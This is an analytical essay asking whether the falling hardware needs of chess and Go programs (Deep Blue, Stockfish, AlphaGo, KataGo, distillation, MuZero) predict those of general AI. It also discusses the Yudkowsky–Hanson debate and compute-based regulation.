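# Why the shrinking hardware needs of chess and Go programs may not predict those of general AI

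## What happened to chess and Go programs, and what is inferred from it

Compute migration is the fall over time in the hardware a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The best-known cases are board games. In 1997 IBM needed a purpose-built supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Twelve years later a program on a mobile phone played chess at grandmaster level. In Go, an older board game that computers took longer to master, Google's DeepMind laboratory used more than a thousand processors to beat a professional player in 2015. Within about five years a hobbyist could run a stronger program on one graphics card. Many people expect the same of general AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, so that a system that first runs in a data centre will eventually run on a laptop. Whether they are right depends on what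 reduced the hardware needs of the game programs, and on whether it also applies to general systems.

### Training, running and memory

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a program performs, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the arithmetic used once to produce a system. Inference compute is the arithmetic the finished system uses each time it runs, for example to choose a move in a game or answer a question.

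A program needs enough memory to hold it while it runs, as well as a fast enough processor. Most of a neural network's memory goes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Parameters commonly take two bytes each, so 50 million fill 100 megabytes and 500 billion fill a terabyte. A phone can hold the smaller network, though it may run it slowly. No phone has a terabyte of working memory, so it could not hold the larger network however fast its processor is.

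Accounts of game programs often confuse the hardware used for training with the hardware used for play. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, learned purely by self-play, meaning that it played against itself and learned from the results. Scientific American reported that its training involved four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), but four is almost certainly the number it used to play. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, chose its moves in matches on a single machine with four TPUs, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Four chips could not have handled the training, because AlphaGo Zero played about five million practice games in three days, or 19 a second. At 200 moves a game, that is nearly 4,000 moves a second, and the program looked ahead before each one. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

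### Search, evaluation and the Elo rating

Search means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo estimates how many lines of play a Go program could search. A Go board offers 361 opening moves and a game can run to 300 turns, so a naive search tree has about 361^300 branches, a number with more than 760 digits. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, which reduces the number, but there are still far too many to search in full.

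A program therefore has to ration its looking. AlphaGo's method gives each candidate move a score and follows the move with the highest:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far after the move, P is the probability a neural network assigned to the move beforehand, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. A move with a high P that the program has barely tried gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as n grows, until the choice depends mostly on Q.

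The evaluation function estimates how good a position is, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. In chess, a weighted count of the pieces already gives a fair estimate. In Go, as Jeff Atwood explains in Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, all the stones are alike and counting them is almost useless for predicting who will win, which is why AlphaGo needed neural networks to judge positions. A program that judges positions well can look at fewer of them, and much of the later reduction in hardware needs came from this.

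The Elo rating measures playing strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. The Wire reported ratings of about 3,200 for the 2015 version of AlphaGo, 3,526 for Lee Sedol (one of the strongest professionals), 3,661 for the top-ranked Ke Jie, and 5,100 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. By the formula, Ke Jie would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero, though this is only a rough estimate because ratings that high rest on games between programs. "A fixed level of play" can still be defined as a fixed Elo rating within one game and one pool of players.

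### The record

The table lists the hardware each program used while playing. The chess figures and those for AlphaGo's 2015 cluster are Atwood's.

| Year | Program and game | Hardware during play | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, chess | Supercomputer with special chess chips, 200 million positions a second | Beat the world champion |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, chess | 528 MHz phone, under 20,000 positions a second | Won a tournament at grandmaster level |
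| 2015 | AlphaGo, Go | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, Go | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4 TPUs | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 |
| 2019 | Pluribus, six-player poker | One server with two CPUs | Beat leading professionals |
| About 2020 | KataGo, Go | One consumer graphics card | Stronger than any professional |

Arithmetic became cheaper while programs came to need less of it. Coding Horror lists the price of a billion operations per second at $42,000 in 1997 and 8 cents in 2015. Pocket Fritz looked at one ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. By an old rule of thumb in computer chess, each doubling of speed adds about 50 Elo points, so a cut of that size should have lowered its rating by some 660 points, and better software had to make up most of the gap.

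The rows are not strictly comparable. Pocket Fritz earned its performance rating of 2898 in one short tournament, against opponents well below Kasparov, so the phone may not quite have matched Deep Blue. In Go, the number of graphics chips fell from 176 to one, about two orders of magnitude, and a 2020 card did several times the arithmetic of a 2015 card. But KataGo on that one card was far stronger than the 2015 cluster, so the hardware needed for a given level of play fell by more than the chip count suggests. Poker offers at most one before-and-after comparison, between Pluribus and its predecessor Libratus, which used a supercomputer in 2017 for the two-player game.

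### The argument in premises

The inference from games to general AI goes like this:

1. The hardware needed for a fixed level of play fell by many orders of magnitude.
2. General ability is a fixed level of the same kind as playing strength.
3. So the hardware needed for a fixed level of general ability will fall likewise.

Within a single game, this reasoning has a good record. After AlphaGo's victories, the University of Alberta course page *AlphaGo* predicted that developers would bring the technology to market and eventually to cell phones, and programs running on graphics cards soon bore out most of that. Predictions that hardware needs would not shrink have been less accurate. Atwood himself wrote in 2006 that chess was so vast that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to bring meaningful gains from then on, but Pocket Fritz won its tournament three years later.

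Premise 1 is close to a matter of record. The usual disanalogies are objections to different parts of premise 2. Game programs practised in exact simulators, which work out the result of a move with very little computation, and received a reward that a few lines of code could check. If general skills lack either of these, premise 2 fails first for training. A game position is small and each program has a single skill, so if general work involves long inputs and many skills, premise 2 is also in doubt for the computation needed to run the system. Games require little stored knowledge, so if general ability requires a great deal, premise 2 fails for memory.

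Premise 2 is also open to a more basic doubt, because general ability has no Elo rating. A system can write good code but know little law, so "the same level on less hardware" may be true of one of its skills but not another.

Even if both premises are true, the step to 3 shows only that hardware needs will fall, not how fast or how far. Chess programs took twelve years to move from a supercomputer to a phone, but the premises don't imply that other programs will take the same time.

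The word "hardware" in the argument also covers three separate claims. One is that a system comes to need less compute to train, which Go supports well. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang credits KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote, with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch. He adds that work that once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He is not certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the comparison is not quite at a fixed level of play. Another claim is that a system comes to need less hardware to run. The table supports this, most clearly in the drop from 48 TPUs to four between 2016 and 2017.

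Games provide hardly any evidence that a system comes to fit in less memory, because memory was never the obstacle. AlphaGo Zero's network had some tens of millions of parameters, which fit easily on an ordinary graphics card. Poker comes closest to a test. Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server without graphics chips, which is very little arithmetic by the standards of Go, yet it needed up to 512 gigabytes of memory to hold its strategy. A program can therefore need little arithmetic but a lot of memory, and reducing one doesn't guarantee a reduction in the other.

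How well compute-based rules work depends on whether the hardware needs of general AI shrink as those of chess and Go programs did. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and export controls on advanced chips are also based on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a lot of hardware. A training saving as large as KataGo's would let a developer match the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold. If general systems come to need less compute to run but still need a lot to train, a training threshold still covers their developers but not other people who later run copies. If they still need a lot of memory, a leaked model remains hard to use outside a data centre. If their hardware needs don't follow the pattern of game programs at all, the thresholds remain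 effective for much longer.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument about what a game program can reveal about general AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether AI would "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, describes this as a rapid and localized rise in one AI's intelligence as it repeatedly improves itself. Yudkowsky expected large gains from architecture, the basic design of the learner. Hanson expected ability to come mostly from accumulated knowledge and from many specialised components that different firms would build and trade. They were debating the speed and concentration of progress, but the debate also bears on hardware because a system made of a great many specialised parts and facts needs space to store them.

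Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had one neural network where earlier versions had separate ones for choosing moves and judging positions. It used no hand-designed features and trained without human games. It was given none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, such as the standard corner sequences and the tactics that experts teach to children, and it played better without it. DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), describes older chess programs, by contrast, as so closely tuned to chess that moving them to another problem takes significant human effort.

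Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He also anticipated the objection that the real world contains many facts that people gathered over centuries and that a machine cannot work out through self-play. He wrote that anyone who relied on this claim should state it openly as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson was not persuaded. He answered that computer science already had plenty of simple general tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. In such systems, he argued, the architecture matters less than the mass of detail. He thought estimates of how complex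 a broad system has to be should come from actual broad systems, which arguably include the human brain and would include artificial ones once they existed. One capable narrow program that runs mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence on that question. He has since kept to this view, which AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, summarises as a belief that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones.

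Several commenters thought Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One complained that his reply listed ways in which the evidence might not apply and never considered how it might. Removing complicated parts had improved AlphaGo Zero, which is surprising on his view. Hanson replied that a large terror attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming worse, but every quiet day is slight evidence of the opposite, and over the whole period the two may cancel out. He already expected people to find another powerful tool from time to time. His point about probability is fair, but whether it applies depends on how many such finds there had been. Another commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth in a row, after similar networks had transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games.

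Later evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post applied again, because a simple, off-the-shelf design with plenty of compute beat many specialised programs and improved again when its makers enlarged it. That favours Yudkowsky on architecture. But such models learn from an enormous body of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. Their reliance on human writing fits Hanson's view, since he had always stressed accumulated content.

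The simplicity of the design is weak evidence about how much hardware general AI will need. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that a blank network and the same network after ten million games are different objects, even though the same short description of the design fits both. A simple learner may still need a vast number of parameters to hold what it learns. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a reason to expect this of general systems. Most of what a person knows comes from other people, and nobody can deduce facts about China from private experience alone, whereas the board and the moves contain everything a Go player needs.

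### The properties that make Go easy

The best-known list of such differences comes from Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student affiliated with the Stanford Vision Lab. He published *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* in 2018 on Skynet Today, a site he edited, as an expanded extract from a longer essay, The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*. Go, he argued, is hard only within the easiest category of AI problems, because it has every property that makes a task easy to learn:

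- It is deterministic: a given move always has the same effect.
- It is discrete: positions and moves come in separate, countable steps.
- It is static: the board stays as it is while a player thinks.
- It is fully observable: nothing about the position is hidden.
- It is fully known: the program has the complete rules from the start.
- It is single-agent, in Kurenkov's term, an odd entry for a game with two players.
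- It is episodic: play divides into separate games, each with an end.
- It is cheap and easy to simulate.
- It is easy to score.

The only challenge he conceded was the branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn. He added that AlphaGo Zero was narrow. The same method learned three board games, but it learned each one separately. He compared it to Deep Blue, another expensive system that could only play a game, though he thought deep learning and self-play would probably prove more widely useful than Deep Blue's methods had.

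Others independently drew up similar lists. Zvi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, noted that Go has a clear victory condition with no intermediate goals, and that a player who sees the board doesn't need to know how the position arose. The Queensland Brain Institute notes in *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* that the training required accurate simulation of millions of games.

Kurenkov's list of properties describes Go well, but it soon became a poor guide to where self-play would stop working. The Skynet Today piece describes the team video game Dota 2, which lacks several of the properties, as far beyond the reach of current methods. The longer essay in The Gradient reports that OpenAI's programs had beaten a team of human players at it, after training on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. Zvi wondered whether a program that trained against itself could play poker, with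 its hidden cards, without opponents learning to exploit it. Two years later Pluribus did so on a single server, although it used a different method from AlphaGo's.

Two games that each lack some of the properties on Kurenkov's list ended up at opposite ends of the hardware scale. His list covers what makes a task easy to learn. He did not ask what makes a finished program small, which may have a different answer. Forecasting hardware needs requires that second answer, and therefore an account of where the savings in chess and Go came from.

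## Where the savings in game programs came from

The hardware a game program needs while playing depends on how fast the chips are, how many positions the program examines before each move, and how much arithmetic it does on each position. Training also requires computation. Developers made gains in all of these areas, though of very different sizes, and several of the largest gains relied on features of board games.

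### Faster chips

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post by hippke on the forum LessWrong, collects speeds for one version of Stockfish, a free chess program that was for years one of the strongest, on processors of different ages. Stockfish examines about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a desktop processor from 2021. That is a 71,000-fold gain in 32 years, or one doubling every two years.

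Even on the 2021 processor, Stockfish examines only about a third as many positions a second as Deep Blue did in 1997 with its special chess chips. Yet it is hundreds of Elo points stronger than Deep Blue was, so much of the improvement must have come from software.

### Pruning the search

A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position. Without shortcuts, a program that looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) has to examine about 30^d positions, or about 729 million for six half-moves.

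Alpha-beta pruning skips most of these positions without changing the result of the search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) lists it among the methods Stockfish still uses. Suppose the program has already found that move A leads to an even position. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. It can drop B at once, because the opponent can choose that reply and the other 29 replies can only make B worse. If the program tries the best moves first everywhere in the tree, a search d half-moves deep examines about 2 × 30^(d/2) positions, or 54,000 for six half-moves.

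In the best case for alpha-beta pruning, each further half-move multiplies the work by √30, or about 5.5, instead of 30. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate that a chess program must run six times as fast to search one half-move deeper, so programs of that time were probably already close to the limit of the method. Later programs saved more by skipping moves that only looked bad, or by examining them briefly. This can miss a good sacrifice, and how well it works depends on the program's judgement of which moves look bad.

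### Cheaper evaluation

Stockfish used to evaluate positions with formulas written and tuned by hand. Since 2020 it has used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a small network of a kind that Yu Nasu designed for shogi programs in 2018.

An ordinary network evaluates every position from scratch, but an NNUE can usually reuse its first-layer total from the previous position. That layer takes a long list of yes-or-no inputs, such as whether there is a white knight on a certain square, and adds up a stored column of numbers for every "yes". With 30 pieces on the board, that means adding about 30 columns. A typical move turns one input off and another on, so the program can update the previous total by subtracting one column and adding another. A king move usually requires a fresh total because the inputs also encode where the king stands. The remaining layers are small enough for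 an ordinary processor to run millions of times a second.

The trick depends on successive positions in a search being almost identical, and it uses some memory. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), a LessWrong question by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, claimed that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 PC had.

### Hippke's experiment

Hippke simulated old hardware to estimate how well a modern chess program would have played on it. He took Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network, and limited how many positions it could examine per move.

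He set the top of the scale from a public rating list, which gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3302 Elo on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 22.5 seconds a move, or 17.5 million positions at 777,000 positions a second. He then had the program play a copy of itself that had half as much time, converted the score into an Elo difference, and halved the time again, for twelve halvings in all. The early matches had 100 games each, and the later ones had 1,000.

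| Positions examined per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first four halvings in positions searched per move lowered Stockfish 8's rating by 97 points in total, and the last halving alone lowered it by 335. A strong program on a modern computer can therefore search far fewer positions and still play well. Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov's 1997 rating of about 2860 with around 86,000 positions per move, one two-hundredth of the starting number.

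Hippke asked when a home computer could first have examined that many positions in a tournament game. In the first version of his experiment, in August 2020, he found that a 100 MHz 486 processor could have done it. That processor was on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's match. On a 1997 Pentium II, the program would have been rated about 3,000. He estimated that better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

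People usually cite the 1994 date, but Hippke revised it in a 2021 rerun. He replaced general speed ratings with Stockfish's measured speeds on old processors, and found that the program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. Actual PC programs reached that level in about 2006. The software gain is therefore smaller than the 1994 date implied, but it is still worth nearly a decade, and a supercomputer would still have been unnecessary.

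The dates are approximate. Hippke thinks his match of speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and he calls his rating of 2900 for Deep Blue a bit arbitrary. His first run gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost nobody had in a 486, though he found that memory made little difference to its strength.

The experiment included one neural program, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which builds on AlphaZero's methods. It needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a slow machine. Hippke wrote in a comment on Christiano's question that neural networks do slightly better than classical programs when compute is plentiful and worse when it is scarce. He suspects this is because a network needs a certain amount of memory no matter how little it searches. A network also has to run in full to judge even one position, whereas a classical program can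 get a usable estimate from a few hundred instructions.

Go seems to be the opposite case. Another commenter there said that KataGo, running on a single processor core and following only one line of play per move, holds an amateur 5-dan rank on a popular Go server, which older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. If both commenters are right, how well neural programs scale down depends on the alternative they are compared with. Chess programs can judge a position with little computation by counting pieces, but Go has no similarly quick method.

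### From Deep Blue to a phone

Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a phone and searched one ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Coding Horror's *Chess* starts its timeline of the Deep Blue project at 50,000 positions per second in 1985, and Pocket Fritz 4 was still slower than that.

By the rule of thumb of 50 Elo points per doubling of speed, a 10,000-fold cut would lower a program's rating by about 660 points. Deep Blue's designers assumed a slightly larger effect when they planned their hardware, 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed. By their figure the loss would be 800 points, and Deep Blue's own program would have played on the phone at around 2100, the level of a good club player. If the phone did match Deep Blue, better software made up the whole difference.

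Chip makers contributed a pocket-sized machine that could examine 20,000 positions a second. On Hippke's list, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 manages 6,200 and a Pentium III from 1999 manages 127,000, so the phone was roughly as fast as a desktop PC from the second half of the 1990s. If the software had stayed as it was in 1997, the phone would have had to be 10,000 times faster to match Deep Blue. That is a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 years at one every two years, so phones would have reached that speed in about 2036.

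This division is only rough, because programs count positions differently and Deep Blue's chips evaluated each one in special circuitry. Both factors have moved further since 2009. Hippke's low-power laptop chip examines 750,000 positions a second, so it could examine the 86,000 that Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level in about a tenth of a second.

### How much was hardware and how much software

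Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. She thought the evidence was consistent with hardware supplying about half of this gain, though she called the estimates very noisy. In one of her cleaner comparisons, a later version of the chess program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than an earlier one on equal hardware. Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and she also estimated that hardware supplied about half of that, in a report that predates AlphaGo.

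Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed more of the improvement to hardware. They fitted a line to the ratings and speeds of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. They attributed the other 12% to other factors, including better algorithms. For Go, they used 104 data points and found a similar gain of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

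The 88% estimate of hardware's share is probably too high. Software and hardware both improved year after year, so fitting a line to strength and computing power credits hardware with software gains made at the same time. Thompson and colleagues defend the causal interpretation by pointing to engineers' own tests, which show that more computing power makes a given program stronger. Tests on a fixed program can also measure how much stronger it gets.

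*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about eight times faster for chess between those years, and giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own testing, which exaggerates differences, so hardware supplied between 30% and 50% of the improvement. The old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one.

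He also tested an older program, Rebel 6, which was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. On a modern server it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From that score he estimated that the modern hardware had raised Rebel's rating to 2689, a gain of 274 points from some 200 times the compute. Rebel therefore gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in compute, half of what Thompson and colleagues' line implies. Hardware closed 23% of the gap between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern machine. Extra compute helps an old program less and less, so hardware's share shrinks as the period gets longer.

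All these numbers combine general improvements in the programs with tuning for bigger computers. Christiano wanted to separate these effects with two tests. The first would find how little compute a new program needs to match an old program running on the old program's hardware. The second would find how much compute the old program needs to match the new one running on modern hardware. Each test gives a ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's. If that ratio is far larger in the second test, much of the apparent progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

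Hippke's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. On its 1994 Pentium, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move, and Stockfish 8 reaches a similar rating with 17,000, a fivefold saving. On a modern machine, Rebel needs 16 million positions to match Stockfish 13 with 20,000, an 800-fold saving. The ratings come from different lists and the Stockfish versions differ, so the fivefold figure could be quite inaccurate. But the gap between 5 and 800 is large enough to suggest that Christiano's worry is justified.

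No single percentage describes hardware's share, because the share depends on whether the hardware or the program is upgraded first. Rebel on its Pentium is rated 2415 and Stockfish 8 on a modern machine 3302, a gap of 887 points. If Rebel is first moved to the modern machine, hardware supplies 274 of those points, or 31%. If the Pentium first gets Stockfish 8, the program would search 90,000 positions per move and play at about 2870, which leaves about 430 points for hardware, or 48%. Grace's "about half" and Hippke's lower figures may therefore be compatible.

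Christiano's first test is the relevant one for judging how much less hardware an old level of play now needs. The 800-fold figure shows how badly old programs use new machines. Hippke estimates that the hardware needed to play at Kasparov's level has fallen about a hundredfold, which is between the first test's result and the 800-fold figure.

### Cheaper training

The savings described so far are in playing games. The clearest case of savings in training is KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days of training on about 27 graphics cards, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF had used 74 GPU-years on the same type of card, about 50 times as much, which is a slightly larger reduction than the 40-fold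 one Jang mentions. AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years, but TPUs are a different chip, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

One of Wu's improvements came from noticing that the network learns two things that require different training data. Learning which positions are winning takes many games, because each game gives only one result, but the moves can be careless. Learning which moves to consider requires the results of a deep search, which in AlphaZero's case meant some 800 simulated lines of play per move. KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its turns (600 lines at first) and shallowly on the rest (100 lines), and it trains only on the deeply searched turns. This averages 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 lines per move, so the same compute produces about 2.7 times as many games as searching every move deeply.

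Another improvement came from the way Go is scored. The result of a game is one bit of information about some 200 moves, and a network that learns only from results gets no direct signal about which part of the board decided the game. At the end of a game, each of the 361 points belongs to one player, the other, or both. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point and what the final score will be, so it gets feedback on the specific areas it misjudged.

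Wu classes the first improvement as general and the second as specific to Go, and reports that his techniques contributed similar amounts. Even the general ones may not transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which treats KataGo as its closest precedent, warns that their usefulness depends on the game, since a split of compute that suits long Go games may not suit chess.

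KataGo cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of play 50-fold, but its final network was as large as AlphaZero's. Wu saved time early in training by starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo passed ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, but its later, stronger networks had received over 15,000, about 30 times as much.

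### Distilling a search into a network

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower system. In game programs, the slower system is usually a search. KataGo's network learns to predict which moves its own search will favour, so the next search starts from a better guess. Stockfish's NNUE learned from the position estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish.

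*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how well distillation works when the finished program doesn't search at all. The team extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. Labelling all 15.3 billion moves this way would have taken one machine 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

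The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters. Its input is a position, written as 77 symbols, and a candidate move. The network predicts which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and chooses the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It does not examine positions after the opponent's reply.

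This program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorisation can't explain its puzzle score, since only about 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The network did much worse against other programs. Its Lichess rating against bots was 2299, and in the researchers' own tournament it finished about 410 points below the Stockfish setting that had labelled its data. By the Elo formula, that gap implies an expected score of about 9%. The network sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions because it gave many moves a nearly 100% chance of winning. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was effectively won, so the finished player still used some search.

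Ruoss and colleagues' large network didn't save hardware either. It has about ten times as many parameters as AlphaZero's 27.6 million, because it stores knowledge that Stockfish works out afresh at each move, and Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow. Their 9-million-parameter version is more encouraging for small machines. It scored 2025 in the tournament, 274 points below the large network but about the same as AlphaZero's position-judging network used on its own, which is three times as large.

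Better design also helps. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) changed only how the network's errors were scored during training, and brought the 270-million-parameter model's puzzle performance close to that of AlphaZero with search. The developers of Leela Chess Zero went further and built knowledge of chess into the network's structure. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) obtained stronger play from networks of comparable size with less arithmetic, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge. One of Leela's later networks, which takes in 64 items, one for each square, plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

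This distillation worked under unusually good conditions. Stockfish can label any legal position in a fraction of a second, so computer time was the only limit on training data. Its labels are estimates, but they come from a player much stronger than the network. The method works only if a stronger player already exists, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher.

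The table matches each saving with the property of games that made it possible. The sizes of the savings measure different things, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

| Source of the saving | Size | What became cheaper | Property of games it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 71,000-fold, 1989 to 2021 | Playing and training | None specific to games, though the programs had to fit in a home computer's memory |
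| Alpha-beta pruning | At best from 30^d positions to about 2 × 30^(d/2) | Playing | Exact rules, and two players with opposed goals, so that one good reply refutes a move |
| NNUE evaluation | About 2 column operations instead of 30 in the first layer | Playing | Small positions, of which each move changes very little |
| KataGo's training methods | 50-fold | Training | Free, exact practice games, and a final board that a program can score point by point |
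| Distillation of search | Removes nearly all the search, but may need a larger network | Playing | A strong program that can label any position cheaply, and a short input of fixed length |

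## Cheap and exact simulators

A simulator is a program that computes what follows from an action, so a learner can practise without real-world trials. For a board game, the rules are the simulator, and AlphaZero's training relied on the rules being exact and needing little computation.

### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes a loop that begins with random parameters:

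1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each following one line of play, with p and v guiding the search.
2. For each position in the game, it records π, the share of the simulations that tried each move. When the game ends, it also records the result, z.
3. It adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π, and v comes closer to z.
4. It plays more games with the adjusted network, and so on.

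Step 3 reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is a sum over the possible moves and is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small constant c times the sum of the squared parameters θ, which keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Suppose the program won from a position that the network had rated 0.3. The network gave the three possible moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search spent 70%, 20% and 10% of its simulations on them. The first term is then 0.49 and the second is 0.99. If the network's probabilities had matched the search's shares, the second term would have been 0.80, the lowest it can be for that search.

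The loop works because a program that looks ahead plays better than its network does alone, so each round gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate.

AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It used 5,000 TPUs to play these games and only 64, of a newer generation, to adjust the network.

### Where the rules enter

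AlphaZero needs the rules of the game both to generate practice games and to look ahead. In a practice game, the rules determine which moves are legal, what position each move produces, and who won. When looking ahead, AlphaZero uses them to generate every position in the search and to detect and score any line that reaches the end of the game.

Looking ahead uses the rules far more often than playing the actual moves does. At about 200 moves a game, 21 million games of Go contain some four billion moves. With 800 simulations before each move, the program also had to compute more than three trillion imagined moves. The results were all correct, and producing them took far less computation than running the network.

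DeepMind's later program MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), looks ahead using a learned model of the game instead of the rules. One part of the model converts the current board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and computes the next hidden state and any reward. A third computes p and v from a hidden state. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board. During training, the model predicts five moves ahead, and training corrects only its predictions of moves, results and rewards.

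MuZero still played its practice games under the real rules, which determined the legal moves at each actual turn, the result of the chosen move and the winner. Applied to AlphaZero's Go run, MuZero's method would have removed the three trillion uses of the rules for imagined moves but kept the four billion for moves actually played. DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate practice games for each board game.

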